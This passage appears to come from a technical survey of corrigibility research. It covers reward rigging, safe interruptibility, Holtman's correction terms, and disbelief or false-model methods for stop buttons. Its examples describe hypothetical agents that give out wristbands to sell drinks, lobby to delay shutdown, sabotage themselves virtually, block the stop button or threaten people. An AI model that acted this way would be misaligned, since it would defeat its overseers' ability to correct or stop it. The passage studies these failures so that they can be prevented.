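Designers can fix this by having the agent judge each outcome by the goal that is correct in that outcome. Under this rule, asking scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But the problem returns if the agent can predict that the programmers will say "cake". In that case, asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. If the agent could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

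To prevent this, Armstrong proposes a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each goal later must equal the probability it gives that goal now. So an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already value only cake.

Even an agent that satisfies this rule may avoid information about which goal is correct. Suppose the agent will soon learn which of the two goals is easy (it can make three of that thing) and which is hard (it can make only one). It plans to do the easy one, for an expected 1.5. Now a reliable source offers to tell it that the correct goal is the hard one. Cake and death would each still have a 50% chance of being correct, so the agent would satisfy the rule, but it would expect only 1 and so would prefer not to listen. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any further fact, and he knew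 of no general agent design that met this stronger requirement.

### Events an agent can rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke work with events instead of goals, for an agent that acts over many steps. A history $h$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The indicator $I_X$ gives each complete history a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability that event $X$ happened in it. Let $I_X^{\pi}(h)$ be the expected value of that number if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from $h$ onwards. The event is unriggable if

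$$I_X^{\pi}(h) = I_X^{\pi'}(h)$$

for every history $h$ and every pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Otherwise it is riggable. A coin toss in another city is unriggable, and a press of a button that the agent can reach is riggable.

Suppose designers want the agent to pursue $R_1$ if $X$ happens and $R_0$ if it doesn't. They can write

$$R = I_X R_1 + (1 - I_X) R_0$$

and this is safe from rigging if $X$ is unriggable. If $X$ is riggable, the agent has a reason to bring about whichever case pays more.

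In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands at the door to customers who are old enough to drink, then works at the bar. Half of the customers are old enough, and judging by appearance is correct two thirds of the time. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one or check the customer's ID, which loses it 1 point. A human then checks 1% of customers at random, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 point from the robot for it. At the bar, the robot gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

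Each job works well by itself. A robot that cares only about the door gives wristbands to the people who look like adults, and a robot that cares only about the bar serves the people with wristbands. Now add the two rewards together. If the robot goes by appearance, it pays a fine for one customer in 300 and sells drinks to half of them, so it expects

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{300} = \tfrac{149}{300} \approx 0.50$$

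per customer. If it gives everyone a wristband, the human catches it with one customer in 200, and it sells drinks to all the others:

$$\tfrac{199}{200} - \tfrac{1}{200} = \tfrac{99}{100}$$

So it gives everyone a wristband, and 99% of the minors can buy alcohol.

### What would have happened otherwise

One repair is to judge the customer by what would have happened if the robot had followed some default policy $\pi_0$. Here the designers choose "always check ID" as the default and replace $X$, "the customer has a wristband", with $Y$, "the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked". Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a policy counterfactual, and define it by

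$$I_Y(h) = \sum_s P(s_0 = s \mid h)\, I_X(\pi_0, s)$$

where $s_0$ is the state of the world before the robot did anything and $I_X(\pi_0, s)$ is the chance of a wristband if the robot starts in state $s$ and follows the default. The robot can learn more about the starting state, but it can't change it, so $Y$ is unriggable. For the concert, $I_Y$ is simply the probability that the customer is an adult.

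Serving someone who looks like an adult is now worth about ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓ of a point, and serving someone who looks under age is worth about −⅓. A wristband doesn't change either figure, so the robot has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. Checking every ID would lose the robot 1 point per customer, but the default policy can still require it because the robot never has to follow that policy.

This method requires a suitable default policy and a world model that the agent can use to predict where that policy would lead. It also means that people can't change the agent's reward by causing the real event. If a manager gives someone a wristband at the bar, the robot treats it at most as evidence of the person's age. This would be a serious defect in a stop button. If the default policy is to do nothing, the robot would ignore a press provoked by its own behaviour, because nobody would have pressed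 the button on an idle robot.

### A random check

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other repair, the causal counterfactual, leaves people in control of the real event. The designers find two unriggable events, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, that can stand in for $X$ and its opposite, and use the reward $I_{Y_1}R_1 + I_{Y_0}R_0$. In the concert example, one event is that the human checked the customer and found an adult, and the other is that the human checked and found a minor. The robot now gains 1 point for serving an adult the human has checked, loses 1 for serving a minor the human has checked, and gets nothing for serving anyone else.

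One customer in 200 is an adult whom the human checks, whatever the robot does. A robot that gives everyone a wristband and one that goes by appearance both serve these adults, and neither serves the minors whom the human has caught, so both expect 1/200 from the bar. After fines, the robot that goes by appearance expects 1/200 − 1/300 = 1/600, and the one that gives everyone a wristband expects 1/200 − 1/200 = 0. In the original version, the fines also favoured honesty by 1/600, but the profit from extra drinks was about 300 times as large.

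After the door, the robot usually doesn't know whether the human has checked a particular customer, but it knows that if the human checked someone who still has a wristband, that person is an adult. So it serves everyone with a wristband, including the 99% of customers for whom it gets no reward. More generally, Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that once the agent can no longer affect whether $X$ happens, it maximises the reward that designers attached to the actual outcome.

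The substitute events have to meet several conditions:

- The agent can't influence their probabilities.
- Each one can happen only if the real event it stands for happens too, whatever the agent does.
- They are statistically independent of the rewards attached to them.
- The agent can never rule out both.

The last condition seems the hardest to maintain with a capable agent. If the robot saw that the human had gone home, it would expect no reward from the bar whatever it did, and would have no reason to refuse minors. Its good behaviour also depends entirely on the 1% of customers who are checked, much as Taylor's agent planned for the rare case of a broken button.

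### Paying the agent at the switch

Both repairs make one reward depend on an event. In 2015 Armstrong proposed an agent that maximises one utility function until a transition and a different one afterwards, and that gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the transition. He adapted this design from his correction for the detonator. It applies only to changes that the designers have programmed the agent to accept, since an agent that accepted any change would let a stranger rewrite its values.

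Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a seamless transition. Suppose that the reward changes from $R$ to $R'$ after time $t$. Just after the change, the agent receives a corrective reward

$$C = V^*(R, h_{t+1}) - V(R', \pi_A, h_{t+1})$$

where $V^*(R, h_{t+1})$ is the most $R$ it could still have achieved, including what it has already earned, and $V(R', \pi_A, h_{t+1})$ is the $R'$ it now expects under its own policy $\pi_A$. If it could have reached 30 by $R$ and expects 12 from $R'$, it receives 18.

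Theorem 17 states that the agent acts optimally for $R$ up to time $t$ and optimally for $R'$ afterwards. The second half is immediate, because by then the agent has received $C$ and can't change it. For the first half, consider what the agent expects before the switch:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(R')] + \mathbb{E}[V^*(R)] - \mathbb{E}[V(R')] = \mathbb{E}[V^*(R)]$$

The two $R'$ terms cancel, leaving the value of acting well until the switch and then continuing to pursue $R$. The agent therefore plans as if it would keep pursuing $R$ after the switch, even though it won't. In the concert example, the switch happens between the door and the bar. A customer with a wristband is worth 1 at the bar, so the correction deducts 1, and the robot gains nothing at the door by giving out an extra wristband. At the bar, it still serves people with wristbands, since the deduction has already happened.

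Unlike the one-step compensating term, this correction depends on the entire history up to the switch, so it doesn't compensate the agent for a lost bet.

Before the switch, the agent is indifferent to how well it will do by $R'$, because the correction makes up any difference. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent would therefore neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, which is a weakness of the method. They therefore call $R' + C$ a pseudo-reward, and suggest subtracting only $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the value of $R'$, with a small $\varepsilon$. The agent would then have a slight incentive to do well after the switch, and so to preserve the arrangement.

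With this change, the robot at the door values each future drink sale at ε. Giving everyone a wristband adds 99/200 of a sale per customer and 1/600 of a point in fines, so the robot goes back to doing that if ε is above 1/297. Even 1% would be too much. To choose a small enough ε, designers would need to know how much the agent can gain by manipulating the switch, which indifference was supposed to make unnecessary.

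### Learners that people interrupt

People can also distort what an agent learns by interrupting it, without changing its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets nothing. The average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Deleting the interrupted trips from its training data can also bias what it learns.

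Orseau and Armstrong instead have the interruption act through the robot. When someone presses the button, the robot follows a separate interruption policy for a while, such as returning to the warehouse, as if it had decided to do so. Whether it then learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it updates its Q-values. Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa move $Q(s_t, a_t)$ a little towards these targets:

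$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, even if the robot did something else there, so an interruption doesn't make going outside look worse. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, which may be the one the interruption forced on it.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in a world with two states. In the first, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or move on for a reward of 1. In the second, it earns 1 per step, but people can interrupt it and make it take an action worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving on is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If the agent yields to at least half of the interruptions, moving on is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody will interrupt it. Orseau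 and Armstrong solve this with a small change to Sarsa, which they call Safe-Sarsa. When someone interrupts the agent, it updates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat this as another seamless transition, in which the policy changes and the reward stays the same. For Q-learning the corrective term is zero. For Sarsa it is

$$\alpha\gamma\,\big[Q(s_{t+1}, a) - Q(s_{t+1}, a')\big]$$

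where α is the learning rate, $a$ is the action that the agent would have chosen and $a'$ is the forced one.

Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility by what happens in the limit, as an agent keeps learning while people interrupt it. They compare how well the agent's own policy and the best possible policy would do from then on if nobody interrupted the agent again. The strong definition requires the gap between them to shrink to zero. The weak definition requires only the average gap over time to shrink to zero, so the agent may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare.

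| Learner | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Q-learning | strongly safe without changes |
| Sarsa | not safe, even in the weak sense |
| Safe-Sarsa | strongly safe |
| Ideal agent for all deterministic computable environments | weakly safe after small changes |

Orseau and Armstrong include the last agent, which no computer could run, as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down. The results for the other learners assume that the world is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. These results therefore don't cover a robot that can fall off a cliff, since it couldn't get back to its earlier states.

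The agent also has to ignore the button sometimes, because if it always obeyed, it might never explore the places where people interrupt it. So it yields to a press with a probability $\theta_t$ that rises towards 1. One permitted schedule is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, the agent still ignores about one press in 14 after a million steps, which is a drawback in an emergency stop. A smaller $c$ makes it more obedient but slows its exploration. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta_t$ could rise faster.

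They also leave open whether designers can easily adapt methods that search for a policy directly, and how to handle planned interruptions. If people stop the robot at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again won't do so. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers several agents that learn at the same time. It also notes that designers can make any policy interruptible at any time, so the only difficulty is what the agent learns from the interruptions.

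### A correction worth protecting

Holtman's 2019 safety layer applies a corrective reward whenever people happen to press the button, instead of at a fixed time. In this version of his car factory, the normal reward function $R_N$ gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one, and $R_S$, which applies after the press, gives −2 and 1. Write $V(A, B)$ for the total reward, measured by $A$, if an agent with reward function $B$ runs the factory from now on. On the step when the press happens, the agent also receives

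$$f_c = V(R_N, R_N) - V(R_S, R_S)$$

The factory makes 10 cars per step, and Holtman's discount factor is 0.9. If we ignore the factory's eventual closure, petrol cars are worth a total of 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 and electric cars are worth 100. The correction is the difference, 100, so the agent expects 200 whether or not people press the button. Without the correction, Holtman's simulated agent lobbied to delay the press at every nonzero level of lobbying power he tried, but with the correction it never lobbied.

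He also simulated a version of the coin and the arm. The agent could gamble for a double batch of cars or none, and could build an arm that would press the button if it lost. With a version of the 2015 term, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was only 30%. With $f_c$, it refused whenever its chance was below 50%, because the calculation starts after the press, when the agent has already lost. At better odds it gambled and also built the arm, since the arm had no downside for it.

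Soares and colleagues found that their agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes this partly to their model, in which the utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can change it. He stores the reward function inside the simulated world, and his agent judges any altered successor by the reward function it has now. Suppose the agent could alter $R_S$ so that it would keep making petrol cars after a press. The original $R_S$ values those cars at −200, so after a press the agent would get −200 + 100 = −100, instead of 100 + 100 = 200 if it left $R_S$ alone. As long as there is some chance of a press, the agent has a reason to keep the reward function that makes it correctable.

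This works because Holtman subtracts a different quantity than Armstrong and O'Rourke do. They subtract what the agent itself will get after the switch, so the correction cancels the loss from any damage the agent does to its later self. Holtman subtracts what a faithful $R_S$ agent would get. Tampering with the real agent doesn't change that amount, so the agent bears the loss.

However, a large enough reward can outweigh this incentive. Holtman offered his agent free petrol cars if it removed the correction, and it refused four but accepted six. He then deducted 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, and the agent held out until the offer exceeded 5,000 cars. But if the deduction is very large, the agent might spend heavily on protecting its reward function from meteorites, or pay anyone who threatened to alter it, even if the threat was hardly credible.

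The agent also needs a reason to keep the equipment it will use after a press. With $f_c$ alone, it plans as if nobody will press the button, so it wouldn't give up even one petrol car to save its ability to make electric ones. Holtman subtracts another 10,000 points from the normal reward whenever an $R_S$ agent, put in charge at that moment, could no longer reach a minimum score. The agent then protects the electric line, and if it builds a second petrol line, it builds one that stops on command. Designers must choose the minimum score and accept a slight departure from $R_N$.

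### What Holtman's proof assumes

Holtman proves that before a press the agent acts exactly like one with the normal reward (including the deduction for lost equipment), and after a press exactly like one with $R_S$. The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. The agent always chooses an action that leaves its reward function untouched.
2. The reward functions give the same scores whichever agent is using them.
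3. The rest of the world reacts in the same way whichever of the reward functions is stored in the agent.

The first assumption excludes successful bribes and attacks. Holtman's example of an attack is a weasel that chews through the agent's wiring, and no agent can stay correctable if it can't stop the weasel. The agent's incentive to protect its reward function makes the assumption more plausible, but the proof assumes that the agent succeeds in protecting it.

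When Holtman tried to do without the third assumption, he found a problem that the assumption had masked. The agent can build a device that reads its reward function and shuts down the electric line if it finds $R_S$ alone. The device never goes off in reality, because the real agent's reward function contains $R_N$, $R_S$ and the correction together. But it does go off in the calculation of $V(R_S, R_S)$, which falls from 100 to 0. The correction then rises from 100 to 200, so the agent gets 300 after a press instead of 200. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage.

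Designers could shield the agent's computer so that no device could read the reward function, but an agent with a mistaken model of physics might still believe that a detector would work. Holtman's better solution changes the calculation so that the imagined agent pursues $R_S$ while the full reward function stays in its memory, which leaves the device nothing to detect. This version needs only the first assumption, which he thinks no proof can avoid.

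Holtman claims that his agent meets all five requirements of Soares and colleagues, but his formal proof covers only normal behaviour before the button is pressed and obedience afterwards. Designers still have to make interfering with the button disadvantageous to the agent, and $R_N$ must give it no separate reason to interfere. $R_S$ counts finished cars, so it does not penalise a helper that builds only petrol engines, and the agent has no specific reason to make that helper stoppable. Here Holtman relies partly on his expectation that an agent unsure of its future tasks will usually prefer helpers it can redirect. That is plausible for a flexible agent, but the agent in his proof plans by $R_N$ until the button is pressed, and it may be quite sure that it will always want more engines. He also reports, from later work, a case in which an agent meets every requirement and still lobbies,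 for other reasons.

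## Acting as if an event could never happen

Until the button is pressed, Holtman's agent and the agent of Soares and colleagues both plan as if nobody will ever press it. This behavior is a by-product of a correction to each agent's utility, but designers could also aim for it directly. They could give the agent a false belief that the event is impossible, or they could leave its beliefs accurate and arrange its rewards so that it acts as if it had that false belief. Effective disbelief means acting this way with an accurate model of the world.

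### A false belief and a constant reward

Let $Z$ be the event that a coin lands heads. One agent, the disbeliever, is certain that $Z$ won't happen. Another, the constant-reward agent, knows that the coin is fair, but its designers have fixed its reward at $c$ in every history where it lands heads. The disbeliever will bet on tails at any odds, because it is sure of winning. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, the constant-reward agent will make the same bets, because it gets $c$ on heads whether or not it bets.

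Their Theorem 13 states that the two agents always behave identically if $Z$ is unriggable, meaning that no policy can change its probability. To prove it, let $\mu(h_n \mid \pi)$ be the true probability of the complete history $h_n$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from now on, let $q$ be the probability of $Z$, and let $R$ be the original reward. The disbeliever deletes every history in which $Z$ happens and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to one. It therefore values a policy at

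$$V_{\neg Z}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_{h_n} R(h_n)\, I_{\neg Z}(h_n)\, \mu(h_n \mid \pi)}{\sum_{h_n} I_{\neg Z}(h_n)\, \mu(h_n \mid \pi)}$$

The denominator is the probability that $Z$ doesn't happen. Since $Z$ is unriggable, this is $1-q$ whatever the policy, so the numerator equals $(1-q)V_{\neg Z}(\pi)$. The constant-reward agent deletes nothing, but it gets $c$ if $Z$ happens and $R$ if it doesn't. It values the same policy at

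$$V_c(\pi) = cq + (1-q)\,V_{\neg Z}(\pi)$$

Only $V_{\neg Z}(\pi)$ depends on the policy. The constant-reward agent multiplies it by a fixed positive number and adds another fixed number, neither of which changes the ranking of policies. So the two agents have the same best policy, whatever the value of $c$.

The proof requires $1-q > 0$. If $Z$ is certain, the disbeliever's calculation divides by zero, and the constant-reward agent gets $c$ whatever it does.

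Designers who can inspect the agents' models can still tell the two agents apart. The constant-reward agent's model gives heads a probability of one half, so designers can use its forecasts about the coin. But neither agent will give up anything to find out how the coin will land, because their choices don't matter to them if it lands heads, and they have already prepared for tails.

Now suppose that $Z$ has a probability of 0.99, and that someone offers a bet that loses 100 if $Z$ happens and gains 1 if it doesn't. The true expected value is

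$$0.99 \times (-100) + 0.01 \times 1 = -98.99$$

The disbeliever expects to gain 1 from the bet. With $c = 0$, the constant-reward agent values accepting the bet at 0.01 and refusing it at 0. With $c = 50$, it values accepting at 49.51 and refusing at 49.5. Both agents accept the bet and would still accept it if the possible loss were a million.

The designers count the 100 as a loss, but the constant-reward agent doesn't, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standard. The same problem can arise without anyone offering an explicit bet. If $Z$ is a flood, the agent will cancel the insurance and sell the pumps to save a little money.

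### A robot that expects a check

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to their concert robot, which gave everyone a wristband so it could sell more drinks. They let $Z$ be the event that no human checks the customer. Humans check 1% of customers at random, so $Z$ is unriggable. The designers give the robot its original reward for customers a human checks and no reward for the others, and it then behaves as if a human would check everyone.

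If a check were certain, a robot that judged age by appearance would be fined for one customer in three and sell drinks to the half who are adults, so its expected score would be ½ − ⅓ = ⅙ per customer. If it gave everyone a wristband, it would be fined for every minor, and its expected score would be ½ − ½ = 0. If it asked for every ID, it would lose 1 point per customer, and its expected score would be ½ − 1 = −½. So it goes by appearance, as the designers wanted.

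At the bar, the robot acts as if a human had confirmed every wristband, but 33% of the people with wristbands are minors whom nobody checked. This doesn't affect the original reward, which depends on the wristband and not on age. But suppose the designers later subtract 10 points for serving a minor. A sale to someone with a wristband would then be worth 0.67 × 1 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63 points on average. The robot would still make every sale, because it acts as if everyone with a wristband had passed a check, and a customer who has passed a check is never a minor.

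### When the agent can change the odds

If the event is riggable, $q$ depends on the policy. The value that the constant-reward agent gives to a policy can be rewritten as

$$V_c(\pi) = c + \big(1-q(\pi)\big)\big(V_{\neg Z}(\pi) - c\big)$$

The agent gains by making $Z$ less likely when $V_{\neg Z}$ is above $c$, and more likely when $V_{\neg Z}$ is below $c$. A fixed reward for shutting down has the same fault.

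If the disbeliever still deletes every history in which $Z$ happens, it ranks policies by $V_{\neg Z}(\pi)$ alone and has no direct interest in $q$. But its choice of policy now affects which histories it deletes, so it can raise $V_{\neg Z}$ by making $Z$ happen whenever things go badly. It manages the news, like the agent whose arm pressed the button if the coin landed tails.

A robot that runs a production line shows how the two agents differ. The line makes 10 units on a good day and none on a bad day, and the two kinds of day are equally common. An inspector closes the line on half of the good days and half of the bad days, and a closed line makes nothing. Let $Z$ be the event that the line is closed. The robot can carry on, bribe the inspector to come less often, provoke him into coming more often, or report itself on every bad day in addition to his usual visits. Each of the last three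 options reduces output by 1 unit on days when the line runs.

| Policy | Chance of closure | Average output if open | Value with $c = 0$ | Value with $c = 20$ | Value to the disbeliever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Bribe | 10% | 4 | **3.6** | 5.6 | 4 |
| Provoke | 90% | 4 | 0.4 | **18.4** | 4 |
| Report bad days | 75% | 9 | 2.25 | 17.25 | **9** |

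With $c = 0$ the robot bribes the inspector, with $c = 20$ it provokes him, and the disbeliever reports its own bad days. The disbeliever's policy reduces real output from 2.5 units a day to 2.25, because closing the line on a bad day doesn't turn it into a good one. (With $c = 0$, the constant reward has changed nothing, since a closed line makes nothing anyway.)

Designers can sometimes avoid this by choosing a different $Z$. In Armstrong's detonator example, for instance, the AI couldn't influence the random device behind the guard's button. If $Z$ is "the device works", Theorem 13 applies, and the AI acts as if the device will fail. It will then prepare for whatever people do after they press a button and nothing happens, which is the problem Taylor found with imagining a forced button.

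### False thermodynamic miracles

An agent that acts as if $Z$ were impossible needs guidance for when it sees $Z$ happen, because it has already ruled out every history that fits its observations. Armstrong proposed a way to choose the false premise so that no observation can contradict it, which he called false thermodynamic miracles.

Suppose that designers will send the signal "ON" down a wire to start a second machine, and that they want the agent to act as if this machine will stay off. Random thermal noise in the wire could, in principle, overwrite the whole signal with a random pattern. This would be a thermodynamic miracle, an event so improbable that nobody ever expects to see one, but its probability isn't zero and the agent can't change it. The designers give the agent a constant $C$ if there is no miracle and its ordinary utility $u$ if there is one. It maximises

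$$P(\text{no miracle})\,C + P(\text{miracle})\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{miracle}]$$

By the reasoning behind Theorem 13, this is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{miracle}]$, however small the probability of a miracle is.

If a miracle occurs, any pattern could come out of the wire. For a 100-bit signal, the chance that the pattern is "ON" is $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. So the agent acts as if the second machine will almost certainly stay off, even though its model correctly predicts that the machine will start.

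The signal then arrives, the machine starts and the agent sees it running. This doesn't rule out a miracle, because the noise may have overwritten "ON" with an identical "ON", which would look the same to the agent. If the agent gave a miracle a probability of $10^{-20}$ at the outset, it now gives it about $8 \times 10^{-51}$. That is still more than zero, and the agent's actions affect its reward only in worlds where the miracle happened, so it carries on as if the miracle were certain.

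No evidence can refute the premise, but it has little practical effect once the second machine starts. The machine is then running in the only world that matters to the agent, so the agent has to plan around it as any other agent would. The designers wanted the agent to act as if the machine were off. It no longer does, although it still acts as if noise had overwritten the signal. Armstrong's construction gives the agent a well-defined way to abandon its earlier plans, but it does not let designers make an agent permanently ignore something it can observe.

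The agent is also willing to sacrifice anything in the ordinary world for a gain in the miraculous one. Before the signal arrives, it would accept a plan that makes one extra paperclip if the second machine stays off and destroys a city if the machine starts. This is the earlier bet with 0.99 replaced by a number extremely close to one. The danger is smaller once the signal has arrived, because most actions then have the same effects in both worlds. Designers could confine the agent to a sealed simulation and use it only to study how an AI behaves under a false belief. However, the agent would then have a reason to escape if escaping would increase $u$ in the miraculous world. An agent that maximised $u$ in the ordinary way might well have a reason to escape too, so the false premise neither creates nor removes this risk.

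### Two agents and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein use disbelief to get a large benefit from agents with impact penalties. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want an AI to aim a laser to deflect it. An agent penalised for impact won't help, because saving the Earth would be an enormous impact.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, therefore share the job. Alice calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and Bob calculates the vertical one. Each starts only if its own start signal gets through, which is almost certain, and each knows that the other is almost certainly running. But each agent's task reward and impact penalty count only in worlds where the other is off.

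Suppose that when an agent is off, its coordinate is chosen at random from 1,000 settings, only one of which is right. Alice's penalty counts only worlds where Bob is off, so his coordinate is random. In those worlds, giving the right horizontal coordinate raises the chance of a hit from one in a million to one in a thousand, so her penalty is small and she can earn her reward. With Bob running, she would raise the chance from one in a thousand to certainty, and if those worlds counted too, a heavy penalty would stop her. The same is true of Bob, so both agents give the right coordinates and the laser hits the asteroid.

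The penalty still discourages Alice from escaping and taking over the world, or from hiding something dangerous in her coordinate, because these would have a large impact even with Bob off. But it doesn't cover effects that require both agents. The designers want one such effect, the deflection, and have to rely on the two task rewards to prevent any others.

This works only while Alice and Bob can't observe each other. If they are robots that can walk around, Alice will sooner or later see Bob at work. She then has to act as if he were off even while she watches him, and the only worlds that count for her are those where some elaborate explanation, such as a trick or a faulty camera, accounts for what she sees. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that both robots' behaviour is likely to become undefined, and that they probably won't keep aiming the laser.

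A false miracle would make Alice's behaviour well defined but probably useless. Her reward and penalty would count only in worlds where noise had overwritten Bob's start signal. If she saw Bob, she would conclude that the noise had reproduced the signal. But she would also have to accept that he was running and that her coordinate would now deflect the asteroid, so her impact penalty would presumably make her withhold it.

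Armstrong and Levinstein consider another way to let the agents move about. Alice could work out a general idea of low impact from the worlds in which Bob is off, with rules such as not taking over the world or filling the universe with self-replicating probes. She could then program a subagent to follow these rules in all worlds, including those in which Bob is on. But the subagent might conclude that giving a correct coordinate also breaks the rules. Designers may be able to prevent this by treating a successful deflection as given when they calculate impact.

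The other, harder problem is that a dangerous rule can count as low impact in every world from which Alice derived her rules. One example is "if Bob is off, do nothing, and if Bob is on, start a nuclear war". This rule looks contrived, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude contrived rules in general. They compare the problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green".

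### Planning in a deliberately false model

The robots fail because their senses contradict the premise they have to act on. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids such contradictions by putting the falsehood in a part of the agent's model that learning never changes. At every step the agent does the following:

1. From its record of past states, actions and results, it learns a function $L$ that predicts how its surroundings respond to each action.
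2. It builds an imaginary planning world from $L$, the current state and its reward function, but leaves out the effect of the stop button on itself.
3. It works out the best policy for the planning world.
4. It takes the action that this policy recommends, but in the real world. If someone has pressed the real stop button, it does nothing from then on instead.

In the planning world, people can still press the button, and the agent may accurately predict that they will, but the press doesn't stop the agent. Because the agent doesn't expect to lose anything from a press, it has no direct reason to use any resources to prevent one.

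Being stopped doesn't teach the agent that its planning world is wrong. The agent's record contains only its actions and what followed them. After a press, it contains the results of doing nothing, which are the same in the planning world and the real one. The agent can learn all it can about its surroundings without learning about the switch inside it, because the designers supply that part of the planning world.

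However, if $L$ includes a detailed model of the agent's own processor, it may predict results from what that processor would do and disregard the action under consideration. The real stopping mechanism would then presumably reappear in the planning world. Holtman argues that a record with some random actions will usually prevent this, because an $L$ that predicts this way will be wrong whenever the agent does something its processor would not have chosen.

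He leaves two more safety mechanisms out of the planning world. One stops the agent after a fixed time, and the other stops it when the utility it expects in the planning world exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 5,000 and the agent normally expects 1,000. If it finds a plan worth a million, such as seizing the world's steel, the second mechanism stops it before it takes the first step. The agent has no reason to choose a weaker plan to stay under the limit, because it plans for a world where the limit doesn't exist.

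The same approach works for changes to the reward function. One of Holtman's agents makes paperclips and has an input terminal through which people can send it an improved reward function. In a step, the agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a reward function that returns $10^{10000}$. An agent that plans accurately would type, and it would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. In the planning world, the agent's current reward function scores the entire future, whatever anyone types later, so typing would only lose it the 10 paperclips.

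This agent behaves exactly like one from Holtman's earlier work that had a compensating term in its reward. So planning in a false model and compensating the agent can lead to the same behaviour, even over many steps. Holtman prefers the planning world because the safety properties can be seen directly, whereas showing them with the compensating term took dense proofs.

A false model also removes the need to occasionally prevent the disbelieved event in reality. Holtman's example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. If it aims to give the answer most likely to come true, it may phrase a forecast so that people make it come true. An earlier design makes the oracle always answer as if nobody would read the answer, but it relies on a subsystem that sometimes hides the answer from everyone, and those answers are wasted. Holtman's oracle instead plans with a model in which nobody reads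 its answers, so people can read every real one. The false belief does little harm here, because people who ask about future risks want to know what will happen if nobody acts on the forecast.

### Threats, and people with a dead button

Holtman's agent has no direct incentive to control its stop button, but it may have an indirect one. It might plan to threaten people with death unless they help it make paperclips. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that blocking their access to the button first makes the threat more likely to work. People in the planning world don't know that the button is useless, so they may resist as long as they can reach it.

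If the people overseeing the agent would always reach the button first, the agent gains nothing by trying to get there before them. If it finds a plan with a good chance of beating them, the limit on expected utility may stop it in time. If the limit doesn't, Holtman accepts that the agent has become unsafe.

People in the planning world may also behave in ways that real people would not. In simulations from his earlier work, people whose input terminal had no effect ended up physically attacking the agent, which affected its real-world behavior in complex and counterintuitive ways. This is a milder version of Taylor's bomb example.

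Designers who can interpret the agent's model well enough could edit the planning world further. They could remove some of the weapons that people really have, so that the agent doesn't prepare for them. Holtman points out that the stop button is already an invisible weapon of this kind. Designers could also give the imaginary people powerful weapons or allies that don't exist, to discourage the agent from starting a fight. Holtman warns that this might make the agent with the input terminal more dangerous, because the imaginary people already have a reason to attack it.

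### Whether disbelief is more robust than compensation

Making an agent act as if an event could never happen is not, in general, better than compensating it. Disbelief has a small advantage when the event is unriggable, and planning in a false model has a few more advantages, but compensation works better once the event has happened.

By Theorem 5, an agent with the compensating term of Soares and colleagues makes the same choices before an unriggable event as the disbeliever, and therefore as the constant-reward agent. The constant reward is easier to get right, because it only requires the designers to recognise the event. The compensating term requires the agent to estimate two expectations for every action, which can introduce errors that a constant can't. If the event has a probability of one half and the agent overestimates the compensation for one action by 2 points, that action looks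 1 point better than it should.

With a riggable event, the constant reward is the worst of these methods, because the agent has a reason to change the odds for almost any $c$. Deleting the histories in which the event happens removes that reason, but so does the compensating term, and the two again lead to the same behaviour before the event, including the news management. Holtman's planning world does better. An arm that presses the button on tails still presses it in that world, but the agent carries on and has to accept the result of the toss. The arm doesn't improve the agent's prospects, so the agent won't spend any resources on building one. Corrections that depend on the whole history up to the press have the same advantage, so it isn't specific to disbelief.

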